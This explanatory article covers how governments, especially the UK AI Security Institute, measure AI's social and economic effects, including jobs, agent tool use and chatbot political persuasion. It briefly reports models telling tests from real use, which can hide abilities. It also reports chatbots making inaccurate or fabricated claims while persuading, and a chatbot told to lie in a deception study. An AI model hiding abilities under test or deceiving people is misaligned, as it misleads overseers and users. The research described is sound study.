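# Government monitoring of AI's economic and social effects

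## AI's effects, model testing and easy alignment

In government monitoring of AI's economic and social effects, public bodies repeatedly measure how people and organisations use AI and the results of that use. They track, for example, the share of firms that use AI, changes in hiring, the influence of chatbots on political opinion, and some people's reliance on AI for companionship. Some governments also do a separate kind of technical work on AI, which is testing the models themselves.

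*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, found only limited systematic data on how common or severe the harms are for most AI risks. Yet the technology has spread fast. The report counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems in February 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, though rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably stayed below 10%.

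### The main terms

Alignment here means getting an AI system to do reliably what its developers and users intend. For example, an aligned assistant asked to sort an accountant's receipts for the month does so without inventing a missing receipt to make the totals agree. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. If alignment meant serving society as a whole, an aligned system could hardly harm society, and the definition would exclude much of this section's subject. Under the narrower definition, a system can do exactly what its users ask and its spread can still leave other people worse off.

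The easy-alignment case is the possibility that ordinary training methods are enough to align even very capable AI systems. For example, a firm could replace its AI assistant every year with a far more capable one, and the developer would need no new technique to make it just as dependable. Nobody has established that alignment will be this easy, but supposing that it will be is useful for asking what work would remain.

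Model testing means giving a model tasks under controlled conditions to learn what it can do and how it behaves. A tester might write 500 fictitious refund requests, some within a shop's rules and some outside them, and count how often the model decides correctly. Even well-run tests have limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which can hide dangerous abilities. Easy alignment might remove the worry about models that behave well only under test, but it would not close the evaluation gap, because part of that gap comes from what people do with a model after the test.

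Diffusion is the spread of AI into use by people, firms and public bodies, and diffusion harm is harm from the widespread ordinary use of systems that do what their users ask. A pupil asks for an essay and gets a good one. If the whole class does the same all year, few of them learn to write, though no system has malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues have a neighbouring term, "systemic risks", for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures, and they put effects on jobs and on human autonomy under it. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for something else, the risks specific to models with high-impact capabilities.)

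State technical capacity is the staff, data, legal powers and equipment that let a government do technical work itself. For example, a food inspectorate without its own laboratory can't test milk and has to trust the dairy's certificate. For AI, this capacity might include engineers with enough computing power to test a model, or statisticians with the legal right to compare firms' use of AI with their payrolls.

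### From capability to public response

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps: the development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a use that could cause harm, an initial harm, and the wider impact. In its running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files, and the wider impact occurs when a foreign state buys the files' contents and uses them to build a weapon.

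Society can intervene at any stage to reduce harm from AI. Developers can decline to build a capability or restrict who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues focus more on adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the resulting damage by making harmful use harder, limiting the initial harm, or repairing its consequences. They note that compensation could even leave people who lose their jobs to AI better off financially than before. Measuring the harm would therefore require tracking people's incomes after they lose their jobs, as well as counting the jobs lost.

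Diffusion harm fits this scheme imperfectly because it often has no moment like the break-in. For example, if a call centre never advertises a job, nobody can date when a school-leaver failed to get it. A slightly different chain works better for ordinary use. It runs from capability to adoption, use, effect and public response, and each link needs its own method of measurement.

| Link | What a government would want to know | Main instrument | What the instrument misses |
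|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do, and does it follow instructions? | Model tests | Whether anyone buys the model, and for what |
| Adoption | What share of firms, workers or people use AI in a stated period? | Surveys | How much of the work AI does |
| Use | What do people do with it? | Usage data: an AI company's records of what people do with its products | Other companies' customers, and events after the conversation ends |
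| Effect | What changed in jobs, skills, opinions or wellbeing because of AI? | Administrative data (records a state already holds, such as tax and employment registers) and experiments | Registers seldom show who used AI; most experiments are brief |
| Public response | Did a law, benefit or training scheme help? | The same registers and experiments, applied to the policy | Effects that appear years later |

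The hard part of the fourth row is showing cause. A register may cover nearly every formal job in a country and still not show why one of them disappeared. An experiment can show cause because the researcher decides at random who gets the AI, but it covers only a few thousand people over days or weeks. Another measure, exposure, estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It belongs with capability, and treating it as a forecast of job losses skips two links in the chain.

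Good performance at one stage may also fail to carry over to the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's own validation but far worse in hospitals.

### An obedient model in the call centre

Suppose a developer trains a model to handle billing questions, refunds and cancellations. It follows company policy, tells callers when it lacks an answer, resists attempts at fraud and transfers callers to a human on request. It passes every test, and within a few years most call centres in the country have bought it.

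Testing a model cannot reveal how managers will choose to use it. One call centre may have the model answer every call alone, while another has it draft replies for human agents and uses the time saved to shorten the queue. The two centres may end up employing different numbers of people, even though the model and its test scores are the same. Where staff numbers fall, the government may do nothing, pay for retraining or change its benefit rules, and to choose well it needs to know which of the two practices is common.

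Call centres show how hard it is to measure AI's effect on employment. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said that their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of agents. But 45% reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents into other business units, while 20% used forced reductions. If a call centre loses a third of its staff each year through ordinary turnover and hires nobody, it shrinks by a third in a year without layoffs. The survey also found that 7% had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to.

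These answers come from managers, who may not know what would have happened without AI. Headcounts don't depend on managers' judgement, but they have a different problem. In October 2026 *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, put the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs tracked other office and administrative jobs until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing.

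That comparison is evidence against a general slump as the explanation. It does not show that AI was the cause, because call centres may also have lost work to better websites and apps at much the same time.

Other accounts report growth. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes a steep rise in overseas call-centre employment and quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports continued growth in the Philippines, despite a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that customer support would be "totally gone". These accounts can be partly reconciled with Revelio Labs' findings. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, and firms there may have moved work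 to the Philippines while they bought AI. But that does not explain the stall Revelio Labs saw across middle-income countries as a group, and the sources may be counting different workers.

What happens to workers who leave matters as much as the total. According to Revelio Labs, 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A government designing retraining would need such figures for its own country, and it could not get them by testing the model.

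### Problems that easy alignment leaves behind

The call-centre model is fictional, but AI developers do expect trouble from systems that work as intended. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It did not claim to know which one is real.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the optimistic scenario, which is the easy-alignment case, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model help supervise itself using written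 principles.

Even if alignment is easy, Anthropic lists deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power among the main remaining risks. Better alignment does not remove them. A fraudster can still get a convincing letter unless the developer has trained the model to refuse. An employer can use the model to make customer service cheaper, which harms service workers who had no part in the request. A government can use it to improve surveillance or weapons and gain power relative to its rivals. The last two effects grow as models become more reliable, because few employers or armies would give important work to a system that ignored instructions.

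Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and its argument is about what could happen, with no estimate of how large the harms would be. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) starts from a more sceptical position and reaches a similar view, treating alignment as only one part of the defences that society needs. Anthropic also warns that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a run of well-behaved models does not prove that alignment is easy.

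Anthropic names AI labs and "third parties such as academia and civil society institutions" as the groups that should study the remaining harms. It describes policymakers as people it might help. The easy alignment scenario therefore gives a reason for somebody to do the research, but leaves open whether the state needs its own staff.

### An early proposal for state measurement

Two years earlier, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a fuller case for state staff in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They argued that AI kept surprising governments because governments had no steady supply of information about it. Their examples of such surprises were facial recognition, faked videos, biased software and recommendation systems that draw people towards extremism. They observed that governments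 already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI.

Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measurement carried on over time. They illustrated the difference with two single audits. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked disparities between demographic groups. Because companies keep updating their systems, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously.

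Their long list of things to measure included the flaws of deployed systems, progress in research, and control over computing power, data and skilled people. Three of the eight pilot projects in their table dealt with AI's place in society: tracking its deployment in economically important tasks to prepare for changes in jobs, recording concrete cases of harm across a country, and following adoption sector by sector. They did not separate this work from model testing, but they conceded that assessing a system's social effects would require research on how systems interact with social forces, as well as technical measures.

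They wanted government to set the aims of the monitoring and keep the core datasets and tools, with universities and companies doing some of the work under contract. They argued that keeping the core work in government would produce results that fit the decisions officials face, give the state people able to advise other departments, and let it use the same equipment for new questions without depending on outsiders. The smallest version of the plan needed only extra money for teams in existing agencies, while the largest needed a new department. They also warned that the plan might fail if the measurement body had weak links to the rest of government and produced figures nobody needed.

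Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a scheme, companies would deploy harmful products that governments had no tools to address, lawmakers would act in haste after unpleasant surprises, and private money would pay for measurement that served commercial interests. Several AI companies now publish data on how customers use their products, which could provide material for such measurement, though publication alone does not show that the figures are slanted. Whittlestone and Clark did not foresee how much governments might want these usage records. They expected governments to examine products on sale, with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. That access is enough to test a facial recognition product, but not to learn what millions of people ask a chatbot to do.

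Some recent proposals concentrate on AI capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports to governments on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, so that officials can tell when to restrain development. These reports would help officials catch a dangerous model before its release, but would contain little about a call-centre model that harms nobody directly.

If ordinary training turns out to be enough to align AI models, a government with a limited budget for technical staff could have them test models, measure what happens as people use the models, or split their time between the two. Would testing or measurement then be the stronger reason for a government to have technical staff?

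## How the UK AI Security Institute came to study society

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models, often before their release, and also studies what happens when people use them. Governments of both main parties have changed its remit, so its history gives some idea of what happens to social measurement when the same budget also funds model testing.

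### A taskforce becomes an institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. UKAuthority reported that the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce, which was to look at public services first. On 2 November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) explained in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department kept responsibility for finding new public-sector uses of AI and building up the country's AI capabilities.

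Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit that same week. In material for the summit, UK officials had limited the agenda to the most advanced models. They thought misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation" were better left to existing international bodies and national policies.

The institute's remit was wider than the summit's. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper, set four priorities for evaluation: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and loss of human control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, damage to democracy and public trust, and systemic discrimination. The government expected to do some of this evaluation after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports, and suggested research on "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of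 integrating AI into society". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had asked for two years earlier.

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the plan's foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, but employment was not among the plan's four priorities. The institute could not regulate, and it would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies released them.

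### What the new name changed

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

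Ministers presented the change as a clarification. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted its focus had been security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which included evaluating biased outputs and systemic discrimination and covered both safety and security.

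The AI Security Institute kept most of its other social topics, though, and added a few new ones. Two of the six risk areas in its *Our Research Agenda*, from about May 2025, concern society. Human Influence covers manipulation and persuasion. Societal Resilience covers what follows when many people and organisations adopt AI, and the institute called it a new activity for 2025. The institute was therefore starting more research on ordinary use of AI within months of taking a name that suggested a focus on national security and crime.

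| Topic | Place in the 2023 remit | Place after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Evaluation priority | Human Influence research |
| Psychological effects | Evaluation priority | Research on emotional dependence |
| Bias and discrimination | Evaluation priority | Dropped; left to the wider department |
| Privacy | Evaluation priority | Some grants to outside researchers |
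| Democracy and trust | Evaluation priority | Partly covered, through AI's effect on public information |
| Jobs | Mentioned in the foreword | On a secondary list of risks to watch |
| Financial stability | Absent from the priorities | A main priority |

### The questions, the staff and the money

The Societal Resilience team monitors how people and organisations use advanced AI and assesses the risks for the government. *Navigating the uncharted*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2025, lists the team's first four subjects: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid; emotional dependence on chatbots; fraud and other crime; and the danger that many AI agents acting at once could destabilise financial markets. All four could arise from systems that do what their users ask, but fraud is deliberate misuse and would fit a security institute under any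 definition.

The team picked risks that current or near-term systems could cause, that could do serious harm, and that it thought it could track and reduce. Labour-market effects went on a longer list of things to monitor, with education, healthcare and justice. This may be because they are harder for an AI institute to track. It can scrape websites, interview users and run experiments with chatbots, but other parts of government hold payroll records.

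The team's plan starts with mapping which sectors and groups use AI and for what, including uses that an employer never approved, such as a nurse drafting patient notes with a private chatbot account. The team then wants to find out who is most vulnerable, build indicators that it can update as adoption spreads, and test possible remedies. The plan also includes interviews, case studies and field observations alongside numerical data, since these can reveal practices like the nurse's before anyone has written a survey question about them.

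The Human Influence team works mainly through laboratory studies with volunteers. It studies open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI characters, and influence too subtle for users to notice. In one study, a player tries to work out another player's gender by chatting, and the other player is told either to be honest or to lie. People and a chatbot take turns in both roles. This lets the researchers compare how well people and the chatbot deceive and detect deception, and see whether some groups of people are easier to fool, without exposing anyone to real harm. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people, and most UK respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human and refrain from expressing emotions. The team's best-known work, on political persuasion, appeared in the journal *Science*.

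A job advertisement issued under the AI Security Institute's new name describes a "Societal Impacts" team with much the same task as Societal Resilience. "Societal Impacts", a phrase from 2023, is apparently back in use.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. Those totals cover every research area, so they do not show how much goes to studying society. The public knows the institute mainly for its other work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a visit in May 2026, when four experts were trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

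In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new post for the institute's chief technology officer. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, close to two years of its earlier budget. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government justified the wider package by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Some of the money could still pay for social research, but ministers did not give that as a reason for the funding.

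### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI began paying outsiders to study society before it had its own team to do so. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced a grants programme with the stated aim of broadening the institute's remit to "systemic AI safety" (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), the programme's guidance for applicants, distinguished this from work on the models themselves. For AI-generated misinformation, for example, the programme favoured proposals to change how newsrooms and readers check what reaches them over proposals to change what a model produces.

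More than 300 applications came in. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel scored those, and the institute chose the final 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, less than half the announced sum. The AI Safety Institute had planned to start with about 20 small exploratory awards and take larger bids later.

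Several projects deal directly with work and public services. A group at King's College London, with two companies that make or use robotic vessels and machines, received funding to study the skills people need to work alongside AI. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on how workplaces can spot and counter AI risks. Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin are looking at AI in the public sector, and Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is designing a way to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-made disinformation could contribute to public disorder after a security incident.

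Judging by their titles, at least seven of the 20 projects are closer to ordinary AI research and mainly examine the design or behaviour of AI systems, for example whether agents cooperate in games or how to run a model on confidential data. Funding this work may be sensible, since markets full of AI agents could fail in ways that no single agent would. But none of the titles describes a repeated national count of AI use or of its effects on jobs. The institute expected findings over the following 12 months. It was paying for ideas and methods with one-off grants of this size, whereas a statistical series would need funding every year.

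### Counting the tools that AI agents use

AISI's most direct attempt at monitoring is a study of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them do things like read a database, send an email or make a payment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted tools that developers had made public and tried to infer from them what agents do.

The count relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting models to other software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools. A calendar server, for instance, might have one tool for reading appointments and another for adding them.

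Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark. He added servers from the directory Smithery and checked coverage against two popular lists. This gave 73,338 candidates. He then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. For 3,854 of the servers, he could also get monthly download counts from the two main registries programmers use to install such software.

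#### Sorting the tools

Claude sorted each tool into one of three groups, using a scheme from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Claude also separated servers with a narrow purpose, such as sending one cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as those that can control a whole web browser.

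To match tools with occupations, Stein used O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what workers do. Its 18,796 task descriptions were too many to show Claude at once, so Claude chose one of 12 broad fields, then a cluster of tasks within that field, then from the tasks in that cluster. This reduced the choice to about 92 options per tool. O\*NET also includes survey answers from workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Stein used these answers to rate how much was at stake.

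Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning labelled samples of 100 items each without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning or action, 78% on the broad field of work and 72% on general or narrow purpose. Their agreement with each other on a server's broad field scored only 0.32 on a standard scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Matches to narrower categories were even less reliable, and Stein did not base his main results on them. The labels are reliable enough to show that the tools are mostly for software work, but not to count the tools that threaten bookkeepers' jobs.

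#### What changed in 16 months

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
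| New servers showing signs of AI help in their making | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools belonged to occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration, but finance had more than expected for such high-stakes work. In high-stakes jobs, the tools usually handled lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorise a prescription.

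The shift towards action is the most striking result, but the data behind it are imperfect. Stein had no record of agents calling individual tools, so he counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a browser server only to read web pages also adds to the count for clicking and typing. Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, one of the two registries, 13 servers made up 79% of downloads, so a wrong label on one popular server could change the totals. It is somewhat reassuring that the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, among tools from registered companies, whose purpose is easier to establish.

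#### What public listings miss

The data exclude private tools that companies write for their own agents. They also exclude ready-made connections, such as one a chatbot user switches on for an email account, because these need no download from a public registry. The people who download servers are mostly developers trying things out. IT tools made up 80% of the use recorded on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads in Stein's figures, which suggests that his main sample leans towards programmers. Half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, but that registry mainly serves Western users.

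An agent with a general-purpose tool such as a browser can book a train, file a tax return or steal a password, and the tool's listing looks the same in each case. Stein expects the method to reveal less about particular industries as such tools spread, and to stop working if agents start writing their own tools whenever they need one. Agents may be partway to doing that, since 62% of new servers show signs of AI help. That figure is probably an undercount because it relies on labels that AI coding tools leave behind.

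The method's advantage is speed. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar connection to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. It would have been hard to survey ordinary users about a product they did not yet have, though one example does not prove that public tools reliably come first.

*How are AI Agents used?* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) did the project with the Bank of England. The growth in payment servers, many of them for cryptocurrency, gives a financial regulator reason to start asking questions, because such transfers can be hard to reverse. But 1,578 servers could together move billions of pounds or almost nothing. Stein recommends using the count as an early scan, followed by interviews with firms and requests for usage data from AI companies. In the chain from capability to public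 response, the count helps with adoption and gives hints about use, but it can't show whether anybody lost a job.

### Who measures the rest

Britain leaves much of that last question to other bodies. The Office for National Statistics asks firms about AI in its regular business survey, and in January 2026 the government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to track AI's effects on employment. AISI supplies technical knowledge and studies particular risks, working with the Home Office on crime and the Bank of England on finance. This puts each subject near the people who can act on it, but the statisticians who know which firms have adopted AI work separately from the engineers who understand what agents can do.

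The United States divides the work more sharply between agencies. It created its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. CAISI concentrates on standards and on testing models, though Stein took his categories from its classification of agent tools. For research on jobs, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, which would use federal statistics to regularly analyze AI's effect on workers.

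The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 proposed something broader, an AI Observatory that would publish indicators of AI's spread and impact in different industries. The hub and the observatory were still plans when those documents appeared, but AISI already had a research team and 20 funded projects.

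## Experiments on AI and political persuasion

The AI Security Institute's best-known research on society measures how much a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political opinions. In these experiments the chatbot argues for whatever position the researchers give it. Because it is following instructions, any campaign, company or foreign state could still use this kind of influence even if aligning AI proved easy.

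### How the main experiments worked

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, July 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments tested 19 language models, from small open ones to some of the most advanced commercial systems of the time.

Each participant read a statement about British politics and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The statements came from a politically balanced set of 707, on subjects such as housing, immigration and tax. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if final ratings of a statement about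 a new tax averaged 58 in the chatbot group and 49 in the control group, the effect would be 9 points.

Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. A single 200-word message had a smaller effect than a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a message and by about 9 points in conversation.

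### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, what it knew about the participant, its instructions and its training.

| Change | Average gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
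| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had given them all the same follow-up training. Among commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably about the same size, differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

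Personal information about participants made the models little more persuasive. Some models received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and others also trained on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point to the persuasive effect. This is evidence against the fear, dating from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that campaigns could win elections by tailoring messages to each voter's psychology.

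The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation about personal experience.

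For the extra training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore cannot prevent a modestly funded group from obtaining persuasive AI.

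#### The loss of accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly worked by adding more checkable claims to the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had another model rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and a sample of its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

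Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining all the most effective methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy by almost five points without changing how persuasive they were. Developers may therefore be able to make persuasive models more truthful, but this would not make them less persuasive.

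### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to change minds, so a government would want to know what chatbots add. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with several groups of human persuaders, who, like the models, typed to participants. The human persuaders competed for prizes, which went up to £1,000 for every group except the untrained one. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had three weeks' notice.

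| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

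Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A change in how people use real money is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in a rating, although the sum at stake was tiny.

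Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the later study to rate the political statements again, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on giving had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

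### Chatbots as a source of information in the 2024 election

Few people ask a chatbot to change their minds. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations with AI were for finding information, writing or handling documents. For example, a voter might want a plain account of a party's tax policy or help with a letter to the council. AISI has also studied this ordinary use, with more reassuring results, and several of the same researchers took part.

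*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, a group the researchers estimated at up to 13% of eligible voters. Asked separately about their sources of political information, 9% of respondents named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Most of those who had used chatbots for politics found them accurate and politically neutral. About 60% felt that chatbots had not influenced their voting intentions, and most of the rest said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote.

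Self-reports can't show whether people learned anything true, so the researchers also ran randomised trials. In the first, 1,147 people rated true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Belief in true statements on the subjects they researched rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

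Other researchers have found much the same in the United States. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave people ChatGPT, Google or no help to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT and Google groups learned about equally. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot from the official voter guide to California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than those with an ordinary digital guide.

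In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than the standard chatbot did. The tasks differed from those in the persuasion experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Participants in this trial were researching facts in order to judge specific statements, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' participants spent the whole conversation on a single policy with a model that was trying to persuade them. Luettgau and colleagues' persuasive model also argued for a side chosen at random, so shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out in the average.

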